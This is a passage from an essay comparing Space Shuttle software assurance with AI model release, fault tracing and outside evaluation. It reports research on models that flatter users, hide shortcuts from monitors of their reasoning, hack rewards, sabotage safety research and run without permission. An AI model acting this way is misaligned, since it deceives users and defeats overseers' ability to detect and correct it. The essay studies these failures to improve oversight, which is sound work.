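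Developers try to prevent this by including examples of the behaviour they want to keep. That protects the behaviour the examples cover, but *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on one task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect did not appear.

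No company would choose such training data, so the 20 per cent figure is not typical of a commercial update. But a reviewer who treated the change as a coding change would have tested only the code the model wrote and missed the hostile answers.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of two commercial models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84 per cent to 51 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task.

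The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing also fell, from 52 to 10 per cent. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those marks as errors, so the fall did not mean that the model had become worse at programming. But a customer's software would still have stopped working if it ran the code without removing the marks.

An average score can hide such changes. Imagine that an old model passes 900 of 1,000 tests and a new one passes 920. The new model may have fixed 20 failures and broken nothing, or fixed 60 and broken 40:

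*920 = 900 + 60 − 40*

A developer who keeps only the totals cannot tell these cases apart. Comparing the results test by test reveals the 40 new failures, which may matter more to customers than the improvement because customers relied on the answers that are now wrong.

Changing handwritten code can also affect parts of it that nobody expected. One routine in the Shuttle's software broke a programming rule by setting a shared value to zero and not restoring it. For years this was harmless, because the order of operations kept other routines from using the value at the wrong moment. Then programmers changed that order to steady the timing of input and output, and from the ninth mission the mistake could stop flight computers. The programme took about three years to find it. A careful reviewer could in principle have found it in advance by listing every routine that used the shared value,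 but a reviewer of retrained weights cannot make such a list.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem quickly, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version.

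OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but together they may have tipped the model towards flattery. In its first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. As on STS-41D, people had approved changes that were harmful only in combination.

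OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged flattery. The company had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and under the Model Spec then in force, the assistant was not supposed to flatter users or agree with them all the time, but the release checks did not test this requirement. IBM, by contrast, said it could show how it had checked any requirement in the Shuttle's specification.

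Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake in the episode was letting the automated results overrule the testers' impressions. That seems right, though it is easier to see afterwards.

*OpenAI's Latest Tech Report* lists several changes the company promised to make to its process. Behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, can now block a model's release even if its scores are good. OpenAI also planned to add an optional trial phase for users, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its automated evaluations. These changes give testers some of the authority that IBM's verification group had.

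OpenAI had kept the old version intact and could roll back to it for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. NASA could not have replaced the Shuttle's software during an ascent. Fast recovery is an advantage where mistakes do little immediate harm, but it cannot undo a crash or an agent's deletion of somebody's files.

### How often versions change

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, while the Shuttle's major software releases came about a year apart. One Shuttle release could take 28 months, but the time between releases is the fair comparison because AI companies, like the Shuttle program, develop several versions at once. Outside testers had only about a sixth as long to study GPT-6 Astra before its successor arrived as they would have had on the Shuttle's schedule.

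The Shuttle team also carried most of its evidence forward from one release to the next. Many test cases stayed valid, and more than a thousand finished modules were available for reuse. Still, more than half of the software's modules changed during the first 12 flights, counting those in which programmers altered only one line. A model's developer can reuse the old tests but has to run them again for each new version.

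### Two sets of rules for change

Aviation regulators are dealing with small networks, and they take an approach close to NASA's. EASA wants the model frozen and documented, and a developer who changes the computer it runs on must do an impact analysis to decide which checks to repeat. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that an earlier certification does not automatically carry over. EASA's rule treats the platform as part of the approved product, so it would have covered serving faults like Anthropic's.

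The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more flexible system. The maker of an approved device normally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has let the maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which the agency approves in advance. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

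- A description of the planned modifications.
- A protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results that the new version must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the developer will control the risks.

For example, the maker of a program that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays might expect hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. Its plan could allow retraining on images from that scanner. The protocol would require the new version to find at least 95 per cent of collapsed lungs in a fresh test set, and to do no worse than the old version on any existing scanner or age group. If the new version passed, the maker could release it without seeking approval again; otherwise, hospitals would keep the old version. The maker could not use this plan to add tumour detection, because that would change what the device is for.

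NASA's board judged each change individually, whereas the FDA approves a type of change and the test it must pass. The FDA's approach suits learned components because reviewers can say in advance which results would be acceptable, even though they cannot interpret the new weights. But the task must be narrow enough for the protocol to list what must not get worse. An equivalent plan for a chatbot would have to cover faults such as flattery and hostile answers after training on code, as well as formatting and every other behaviour that somebody relies on. Developers could still write useful plans for limited changes, such as teaching a customer-service model about a new product, if the model is used only for that service.

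### The cost of staying frozen

Strict release control means living with known faults. By the seventh Shuttle flight, the programme had more than 200 pages of exceptions, which described known ways the software departed from what it should do. Crews carried a list of the most important ones. Richard Parten, a NASA software manager, said that a note or waiver was sometimes better than a correction, and added, "We are dependent on smart pilots." NASA could rely on a few highly trained astronauts to remember the exceptions, but a company cannot expect this of millions of chatbot users.

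The world also changes after a system is frozen. The Shuttle's programmers could count on gravity staying the same, but driverless taxis meet new road layouts and people keep finding new ways around chatbots' safeguards. If strict release control had made Waymo take two years to correct its cars' behaviour around school buses, it would have prolonged the danger.

Developers can reduce the need for retraining by keeping the parts that must change outside the weights. They can update a map, a list of closed roads, a filter or a document that the model consults, much as NASA updated mission constants. These updates are easier to inspect and reverse than retraining, but they still need tests because changing a prompt or document can affect seemingly unrelated answers.

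The right interval between releases therefore depends on whether delay or regressions are the greater danger. The physics behind a cruise-altitude network hardly changes, so an old version stays useful and there is little reason to hurry. For a model under attack, waiting a year for a correction could be worse than releasing one with some regressions. Customers who build on general-purpose models often want stability too. Several companies let them choose a version by its release date but eventually withdraw it, so the customers have to retest.

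### A release procedure for models

Developers could adopt most of the Shuttle's procedure with current methods. The table follows one proposed change, and the step in the third row has no good counterpart for machine-learned models.

| Step | Shuttle software | A learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the request | A board rules on a written change | A board rules on what should improve and what must not get worse |
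| Build and identify the version | The build group assembles approved modules; others rebuild them and compare the bits | Developers record the data and training run, then fingerprint the weights, prompts, settings and serving software |
| Review what changed | Engineers read the changed lines and work out what else they affect | No good counterpart: the changed weights do not reveal the changed behaviour |
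| Retest | Testers check the change and rerun selected older tests | Testers rerun everything and compare results case by case; hands-on testers can block the release |
| Check the installed system | The integration laboratory runs the software with the vehicle's hardware | Testers compare outputs on every type of hardware that will serve the model |
| Release | NASA loads the software for one mission | A few users receive the model first, with limits on what it may do |
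| Recover | Programmers patch the software, or the crew switches to the backup | Operators restore the previous version, which they have kept ready |

Without the third step, developers have to make the fourth much larger, because they cannot tell which tests a change makes unnecessary. For a small network, proof might fill the gap. A verifier could try to show that the new version differs from the old one by no more than *ε* on every input outside the set *C* that the engineers meant to change:

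*|f_new(x) − f_old(x)| ≤ ε for every permitted x outside C*

The X-ray program is probably too large for a useful proof of this kind, and its maker would struggle to define *C* in terms of pixels. Nobody can produce such a proof or define *C* for a general-purpose model. Its developers can only run more tests, and they may still miss a change that no test was designed to detect, as OpenAI did when its model became more flattering.

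## Can errors be traced to causes and kept from recurring?

When a test or a user exposes a fault, developers can correct that one case or look for its cause. The Shuttle group did both. For every fault, including those that inspectors caught before the software was built, it recorded the version and lines involved, how severe a failure would be and what the crew should do about it. The National Research Council adds that the group recorded how long the fault had existed and why nobody had found it sooner. That last entry showed which inspection or test needed to change.

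### The lock-up of September 1981

In 1981 a fuel spill loosened some of the Shuttle's tiles and delayed its second flight by about a month, so the crew went back to Houston for more practice. On 30 September they simulated an emergency in which all three main engines failed and the Shuttle headed for Rota, Spain. A fault that had also been present on the first Shuttle flight made all four primary computers stop responding, and a large X appeared on the screens they controlled. After ten seconds the crew switched successfully to the backup software.

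Jack Clemons, the IBM manager in charge of developing and verifying the software, described the search for the cause in the 1984 interview cited earlier. *Excerpt from the Case Study of The Space Shuttle Primary Control System* (Gifford and Spector, 1984) reprints part of that interview. Four or five of IBM's best people spent two days on the search. They started where the program had gone wrong and worked backwards to a routine that controlled propellant valves. The routine ran in several passes and stored the number of the next step. On each pass, the computer jumped to the section of code with that number.

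Suppose a routine has three sections and uses a counter to choose which one to run on each pass. The routine adds 1 to the counter after each pass, but whatever starts the routine must first set the counter to 1. If something interrupts the routine after two passes, the counter is at 3. If the program then restarts the routine without resetting the counter, the next three passes will call for sections 3, 4 and 5, but sections 4 and 5 don't exist.

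The Shuttle's software did not check the number, so the computers jumped into unrelated instructions. Orr explains that those instructions eventually altered a record the processor used to keep track of its work. The change set an overflow flag and switched on an interrupt that was normally off. The operating system caught the interrupt, logged it and restored the record with the flag still set, which caused the interrupt again. All four computers were caught in this loop at once, repeating it every 345 microseconds and doing nothing else.

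Clemons and Orr agree that the fault was the missing reset, but they differ on what started the routine a second time. Clemons recalled that the crew had stopped it earlier in the ascent and that another part of the software called it later. Orr writes that it restarted because the software detected the third engine's failure between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second's.

### Seven questions

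Clemons's team noticed that the fault resembled three or four milder ones. All were in routines that needed more than one pass and went wrong when interrupted and restarted. The routine for the Shuttle's vent doors, for example, ordered the doors to open on its first pass and checked on its second that they had opened.

IBM gave the reports of these errors to three fairly recent graduates, who spent about a week and a half turning them into seven questions to ask of any such routine. Orr's list also has seven:

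1. What starts the activity, and what ends it?
2. What does the code do if data that should stay constant changes partway through?
3. What if a value used in a decision is not one the programmer expected?
4. What if the activity restarts before it has finished?
5. What if something stops it early?
6. What if it takes longer than expected?
7. What if it starts again after ending, normally or otherwise?

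IBM tested the questions before relying on them. A randomly chosen group of analysts and programmers applied them to a handful of modules, some of which contained known faults of this kind. The group found every fault and raised several false alarms. Everyone in the organisation then applied the questions to all the modules and found about 35 suspected faults. Seventeen were real, and one was serious. If a launch hold interrupted the countdown and the ground did not send a reset signal, the Shuttle would lose a safety check on its boosters during ascent. IBM corrected this fault before the next flight.

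The team also added the multi-pass checks to its design and code inspections. More generally, Orr concludes that code should handle and log values its programmer did not expect, and that testers should read the log after every test.

Even so, the 1981 search missed the error described earlier, which could leave the steering jets without propellant if a second engine failed during a particular 1.5 seconds. The error falls under the second question, and Orr writes that the search should have caught it. Somebody had apparently looked at the variable and explained the problem away, because the requirements for aborts were confusing. Engineers found the error in March 1986, and Orr lists 24 missions that launched with it. At least five of the crew-threatening errors he describes involved the same propellant connections.

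The group also applied the lesson of one frightening error narrowly. In 1993 the National Research Council found that inspectors explicitly considered abnormal conditions only for multi-pass routines and for the ends of loops.

### What counts as a cause in a network

Suppose the runway network's estimates are off by three metres whenever the runway is wet. Engineers can record the failure as thoroughly as IBM did, by saving the picture, the weights and the software that ran them. But they can't trace it to a faulty instruction, because every multiplication was correct. They have to look for a change to the training that would have prevented the failure.

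If a network makes errors on wet runways, the training data might contain few wet runways, or wrong labels for them. The loss might give too little weight to large errors. Someone might have made a mistake in the training procedure, such as stopping too soon. The cause might also be chance, because a different random start would have produced a network without the problem.

The most reliable way to tell these apart is to retrain several times with one thing changed. Suppose the engineers train ten networks from different random starts, and nine make the error. They then train ten more with extra pictures of wet runways, and only one makes it. If the pictures made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in about 1 in 1,000 such experiments. The engineers have found a cause they can act on, although they still do not know how the weights produce the error.

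If the test set also had few wet runways, developers can explain why earlier checks missed the fault. They can also change the data requirements for every later network. Most of the Shuttle group's response can therefore be reproduced for a small network. Developers cannot afford to train the largest models 20 times to explain one fault, so they repeat only the last stage of training, experiment on smaller models, or use methods that estimate the answer without retraining.

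### Tracing behaviour to data and features

One of these methods estimates how much a training example *z* affected the model's answer to a question *x*. A training step on *z* moves the weights by −*η*∇*L(z)*, so the loss on *x* changes by approximately:

*ΔL(x) ≈ −η ∇L(x) · ∇L(z)*

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on *z* makes the answer to *x* more likely. A program can score every training example this way and list the most influential ones.

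In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues applied a refined version of the influence method to a model with 8 billion weights and searched more than 160 billion tokens of training text. The method was better than ordinary keyword search at finding passages that changed the model's answer when the model trained on them again, but keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact in the answer. An investigator who looks only for text that resembles the failure may therefore pick the wrong cause.

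Sometimes no one could recognise the cause of an error by reading the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same original model on those sequences. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, though the data contained only numbers. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different originals. Investigators therefore need to know which model produced the data as well as what the data contains.

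Other researchers look inside the trained model for features, patterns of activity that tend to appear with a recognisable idea. If suppressing a feature stops a behaviour, the feature probably helped to produce it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how well investigators can use such methods. For the test, researchers trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scored its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data identified the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

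This result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted one definite cause, and the training data contained documents describing the flaws. Accidental faults may have several causes, none of them written down. The successful teams also used several methods, so the result does not measure how much the features contributed.

A feature also explains only how the model produces a behaviour, and developers need to know what in training encouraged it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. For example, if answers that tamper with a test get higher scores on average than honest ones, training will tend to favour tampering. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, want to use such measurements to design repairs that address the cause.

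### A penalty applied to the wrong text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning is a much less dependable record of a mistake's cause than the Shuttle's error logs. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which researchers slipped hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time. DeepSeek R1, another company's model, did so 39 per cent of the time.

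Google found that a training mistake can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what the model did. In a small run that was not part of any production model, it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn a good score without doing the task properly) to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

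The table combines these figures, assuming that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent as the signs of them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts (100 at the start) | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Anyone who judged the run by the model's choice of words would have thought the penalty was working, while unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

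In a comparable Google run where the scoring no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, though it comes from only one pair of small runs. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because models often discover more shortcuts as training goes on and the comparison covered only mentions.

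Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy is a change of process in the Shuttle group's sense. Because the mistake was in how people set up the training, Google can also look for similar mistakes by checking every run for a score that depends on the reasoning. A conventional program could do much of this checking.

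Developers can't always get this far. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' misbehaviour.

### Whether a repair covers the whole class

IBM could define its class of faults by the structure of the code, list every routine that needed more than one pass, and ask the same questions about each. Developers of a neural network usually have to define a class by what goes wrong, such as failing to detect pedestrians in dark clothes or tampering with tests. They cannot list the places in the weights where other faults of the same class might be.

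For a small network with a precise requirement, a verifier can check for the whole class of errors. It could check, for every input in the stated range, whether a retrained collision-avoidance network satisfies the property that the old one violated. A successful proof would be stronger than IBM's search, which depended on people answering the questions correctly.

General-purpose models need tests on cases that played no part in the repair. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers, most of them at Anthropic, let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, and it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. After ordinary safety training on conversations, it behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The repair left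 much of the problem in place, and the conversational tests alone would not have shown it.

A change closer to the cause worked better. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still learned to cheat, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Apparently much of the harm arose because the model had learned to cheat while treating cheating as wrong. This supports the Shuttle group's practice of looking for a root cause, although IBM would not have accepted a partial fix for a fault that could kill a crew.

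Developers could routinely measure repairs in this way. Faisal reports that Gray Swan's cheating test covers 11 environments. A developer could design a repair using failures from five environments and test it on the other six. If cheating fell as much in the six as in the five, the repair would probably work beyond the failures used to design it. It might still miss kinds of cheating that none of the 11 environments allows. The developer would also need to rerun the older tests, in case retraining had side effects.

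Developers can currently show that a repair removed a class of faults if those faults follow a pattern in their training software, or if they can prove the relevant property of a small network. For large models, they can usually show only that failures became rarer in the cases they tested.

A blind experiment could test whether investigators can trace errors to their causes and keep them from recurring. Researchers would plant bad data in one model, a flawed reward in another and a procedural error in a third. A fourth model's failures would come only from chance. Investigators who did not know which model was which would name each cause and predict other failures it should produce. Developers would then retrain the models from several random starts, removing only the named cause. They would also repair a second set of copies by training them only on the reported failures. Outsiders would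 write new cases to test both sets.

Investigators would have a method comparable to IBM's seven questions if removing the named cause eliminated nearly all the new failures and training on the reported failures did not. Planted causes may be easier to find than natural ones, so developers would also need to publish the faults they find in service, the causes they assign to them, and whether the same kinds of fault recur in later versions.

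## Can the cost, teams and independence be reproduced?

IBM was able to have everyone in its organisation recheck every module after one lock-up because NASA paid for the time. In the mid-1990s the Shuttle group had about 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year for 420,000 lines of code, or about $83 per line per year (roughly $175 in 2026 money).

### What a line of Shuttle code cost

People often quote much higher figures. Ganssle, an embedded-software writer, puts the Shuttle's code at $1,000 a line and an ordinary product's at $20 to $40. Cook repeats a rumour of $1,500. Someone on a programmers' wiki page about Fishman's article calculated about $1,600 by assuming that the group had spent $35 million a year for 20 years. Brady (2000), in *Writing better software*, quotes an online post that gives $5,000. The person who posted it had heard the figure in a 1992 programming class,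 from a lecturer who worked on the software at IBM.

The answer depends mostly on what people count. The table rows based on NASA's whole budget include the 90,000 lines of backup software.

| What is counted | Cost | Lines | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of the group's budget, flight code only | $35 million | 420,000 | $83 |
| The same budget, with the ground software added | $35 million | 1.82 million | $19 |
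| One year of NASA's spending on developing and assuring the software | $100 million | 510,000 | $196 |
| Twenty years at the group's budget | $700 million | 420,000 | $1,667 |
| Twenty years at NASA's whole budget | $2 billion | 510,000 | $3,922 |

The last two rows assume that spending never changed, which is certainly wrong, but a better estimate would be hard to make. When Simmons and colleagues tried to work out what each of the software's main functions had cost, they found that IBM had changed the categories in its monthly reports in 1980 and again in 1981.

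Most of the program stayed the same from year to year, which none of these figures takes into account. The releases of 1983 to 1991 changed about 17,000 lines a year, or around $2,000 per changed line at the mid-1990s budget. This calculation mixes figures from different years, but it gives a better idea of how much care NASA was paying for.

Some of this spending replaced spending on later repairs. The group did about a third of its work on new software before anyone wrote code. John Munson of the University of Idaho told Fishman that elsewhere 80 per cent of a program's cost came after programmers first wrote it.

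### Why weights have no comparable price

At $83 a weight, a model with a trillion weights would cost $83 trillion a year, most of the world's economic output. The comparison makes no sense, because nobody works on weights one at a time. Developers pay for computing, and a common approximation for the number of operations in training is:

*C ≈ 6ND*

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. The cost per weight is therefore 6*D* times the price of one operation. If *D* is a trillion and a dollar buys 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, each weight costs less than a thousandth of a cent. Training on twice as much text doubles that cost without any more careful checking. On the Shuttle, a higher price per line mostly paid for more reading and testing.

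### What developers spend on safety

The share of effort that goes to checking is a more useful comparison. IBM's verification group was almost as large as its development group, and NASA spent about 3 per cent of its software budget on additional checking by Intermetrics.

The closest figure from an AI company is much lower. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 per cent of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, 2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12 per cent of the same total. The estimate excludes salaries and does not separate safety testing from other safety work. No other leading developer seems to have published a comparable figure. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to a team working on the control of far more capable AI, but *Fortune* reported a year later that the team never received that much.

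The sums spent on safety may still be large. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone to research and development, safety work would have used about $600 million at the July rate. The true figure must be lower, because much of the computing serves customers. But even a third of that $600 million would be close to what NASA spent on the Shuttle software in a whole year, after adjusting for inflation. A shortage of money is therefore a poor explanation for any lack of rigour at the richest companies.

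Outsiders also need to know that companies count honestly. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every computing job with its purpose and publish the totals. They argue that the basic version would need stronger auditing to verify a slowdown.

Extra computing for safety has to come from customers or from work on more capable models. Gan (2026) models both choices in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. When the starting chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, taking computing from customers early on lowers it to 14 per cent. The lower figure depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, a speed nobody has measured.

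### Whether rigour has become cheaper

Formal proof used to be too expensive for most software. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved the 8,700-line core of an operating system correct, which took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. In mathematics, Georges Gonthier's team spent six years, until 2012, on a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups.

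In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the whole classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, dozens of AI agents directed by its staff did the work in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A month earlier Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents directed by one researcher wrote in 11 days. Work that took specialists years now takes weeks, but running so many agents uses a lot of computing, and these figures don't show what it cost.

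Evidence about software is older and less dramatic. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Success rates ranged from 27 per cent in Lean to 82 per cent in Dafny, a language designed for proof, matching the range Tegmark reports. Today's models would probably do much better, but most of the tasks were tiny compared with the Shuttle's software.

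Fermat's theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means, so a reader who trusts the proof checker needs to examine only that line and a few definitions. The Shuttle's specifications ran to 40,000 pages, and proving that software meets its specification does not reveal mistakes in the specification. For example, a program that always returns an empty list meets a specification that requires only a sorted list. The rendezvous calculation that failed on Endeavour met its requirements, so a proof would not have caught the fault either.

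Cheap proof therefore helps most when engineers already have a good specification. It makes checking the code much cheaper, and engineers can spend the savings on checking the requirements.

A faster prover helps much less with a network's weights. It can prove only true statements, and the pedestrian detector in the earlier example misses one person in 100, so no prover can show that it never misses anyone. Even a true statement about a large network may have no proof short enough to find, because there may be no simple reason why the network is right. Small networks with precise requirements do benefit, since it would be practical for engineers to repeat the proofs after every retraining.

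### Replacing the learned component with proved code

If AI can write proved programs cheaply, developers could sometimes do without the learned component. This is a serious option for functions that somebody can specify exactly, such as advice on cruising altitude. But Collins chose a network for that job because the conventional algorithm needed much more computing, so an AI-written replacement would have to be fast as well as correct.

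The option fails for recognising pedestrians because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. An AI system might write an enormous conventional program that recognises people well, and engineers could at least read it. Without a definition, though, they could not prove that it recognises pedestrians, and would have to test it much as they test a network.

Proved code looks more promising for the software around the network. AI could help write and prove the monitor, the fallback, and the compiler and software that run the model. One of the faults that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 was in a compiler, which is ordinary software with a fairly clear specification. Developers could also use proved code for any part of the job that does not need learning, which would leave a smaller learned component to test.

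### Whether the teams stay

The Shuttle's software group had unusually experienced people. The National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992) reports that IBM's 153 workers had spent an average of 13 years on Shuttle software. IBM thought a newcomer needed at least two years to understand the software.

The usual account of the Shuttle software group omits the workforce instability of 1993 to 1998, which came while aerospace companies were merging. The project's own *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* also mentions problems with morale. IBM gave up the group in 1994, and Lockheed Martin owned it by the time Fishman visited in the middle of the unstable years and described its office as calm and stable. The 1992 committee had warned that newer projects, such as the space station, would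 draw experienced people away.

Fishman writes that the Shuttle software group designed its process not to depend on any one person, and anyone could look up why each line of code was written as it was. A newcomer to an AI company can look up how developers trained a model, but not why a weight has its value, so more of what the team knows stays in people's heads.

No AI company has staff with 13 years' experience on one system, because the systems are too new. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of the people Anthropic hired stayed for at least two years, compared with 67 per cent at OpenAI. Those figures cover all staff, not just those who work on safety. IBM estimated that people needed about two years to begin to understand the Shuttle's software, and a third of OpenAI's recruits would have left by then. AI researchers may learn their systems more quickly,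 but those systems also change faster than the Shuttle's software did.

Safety teams have had particular trouble staying together. OpenAI promised one such team a fifth of its computing, but broke it up less than a year after announcing it, when both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, joined Anthropic, so OpenAI lost his experience but the field kept it. When a Shuttle programmer left for another industry, few other organisations could use what he knew about the software.

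### Why NASA added an outside check

Investigations after the Challenger accident found a weakness in how NASA checked the Shuttle's software, although software had not caused the accident. A National Research Council panel reported in 1988 that IBM carried out the "independent" verification of its own software, with some checks by NASA's Johnson Space Center. This finding added to the pressure that led NASA to hire Intermetrics.

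*Space Shuttle* (1991), a report by GAO, the office that audits US government spending, found that NASA had acted on only 6 of the contractor's 219 recommendations. NASA said the problems the contractor found were insignificant or ones that NASA's own process would have caught.

The 1992 committee disagreed. It counted 37 error reports that the outside checkers had written or prompted, 12 of them for severity 1 errors. Four of the 37 involved dangerous interactions between IBM's primary software and Rockwell's backup, which neither company had much reason to look for. One of these errors could have shut down all the main engines.

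Twelve is surprisingly high, since Orr lists only 17 severity 1 errors in the primary software over 30 years and attributes most of them to other finders. The two counts probably cover different things, because the outside checkers also examined the backup and main-engine software and were involved before the code was finished. NASA had asked the committee not to evaluate Intermetrics' performance, so the committee's evidence is less complete than it looks.

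The committee thought the check cost little compared with the loss it might prevent. A replacement orbiter had cost about $2 billion, so the check, at $3.2 million a year, would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of losing an orbiter by 1 in 625, without counting lives. Nobody could measure whether it did, and the committee wrote that the risk of software accidents could not be accurately assessed.

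The committee also argued that people who value consensus can talk one another out of a doubt, and that a solution proposed by the customer can end the discussion too early. It had seen no case of this on the Shuttle but thought the risk significant. A manager in IBM's old verification group made a similar point to Fishman, saying that developers were more careful because they knew somebody else would look at their work.

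### What outside evaluators can see now

The National Research Council's 1993 report divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. The table applies the same division to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Part of independence | Meaning | Intermetrics and the Shuttle | METR and AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | The checkers have their own tools and did not develop the system | Good | METR runs its own tests, but companies supply the models and much of the information |
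| Managerial | The checkers decide what to examine, how and when | Little: a Shuttle board controlled the scope | METR writes its own conclusions, but companies control access and can remove evidence |
| Financial | An outside body controls the budget | Little: the Shuttle programme paid and directed the contractor | METR accepts donations, but needs good relations with the companies |

Evaluators' access to AI models has improved quickly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could not veto the report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop.

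METR acknowledges that any company could leave the exercise without the public learning of it, until the company had approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact what they had shared. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and wrote that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. Intermetrics, by contrast, could investigate only what NASA allowed, but NASA had no competitors to hide the results from.

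Outside evaluators can still disagree with a company in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the staff survey it cited was small and poorly framed. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access like an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess.

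In the first published result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe some of what was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, whereas the 1992 committee could publish its error counts.

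Evaluators also depend on staff who will answer their questions. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

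The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak, who led the 2025 sketch of a control argument described earlier, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

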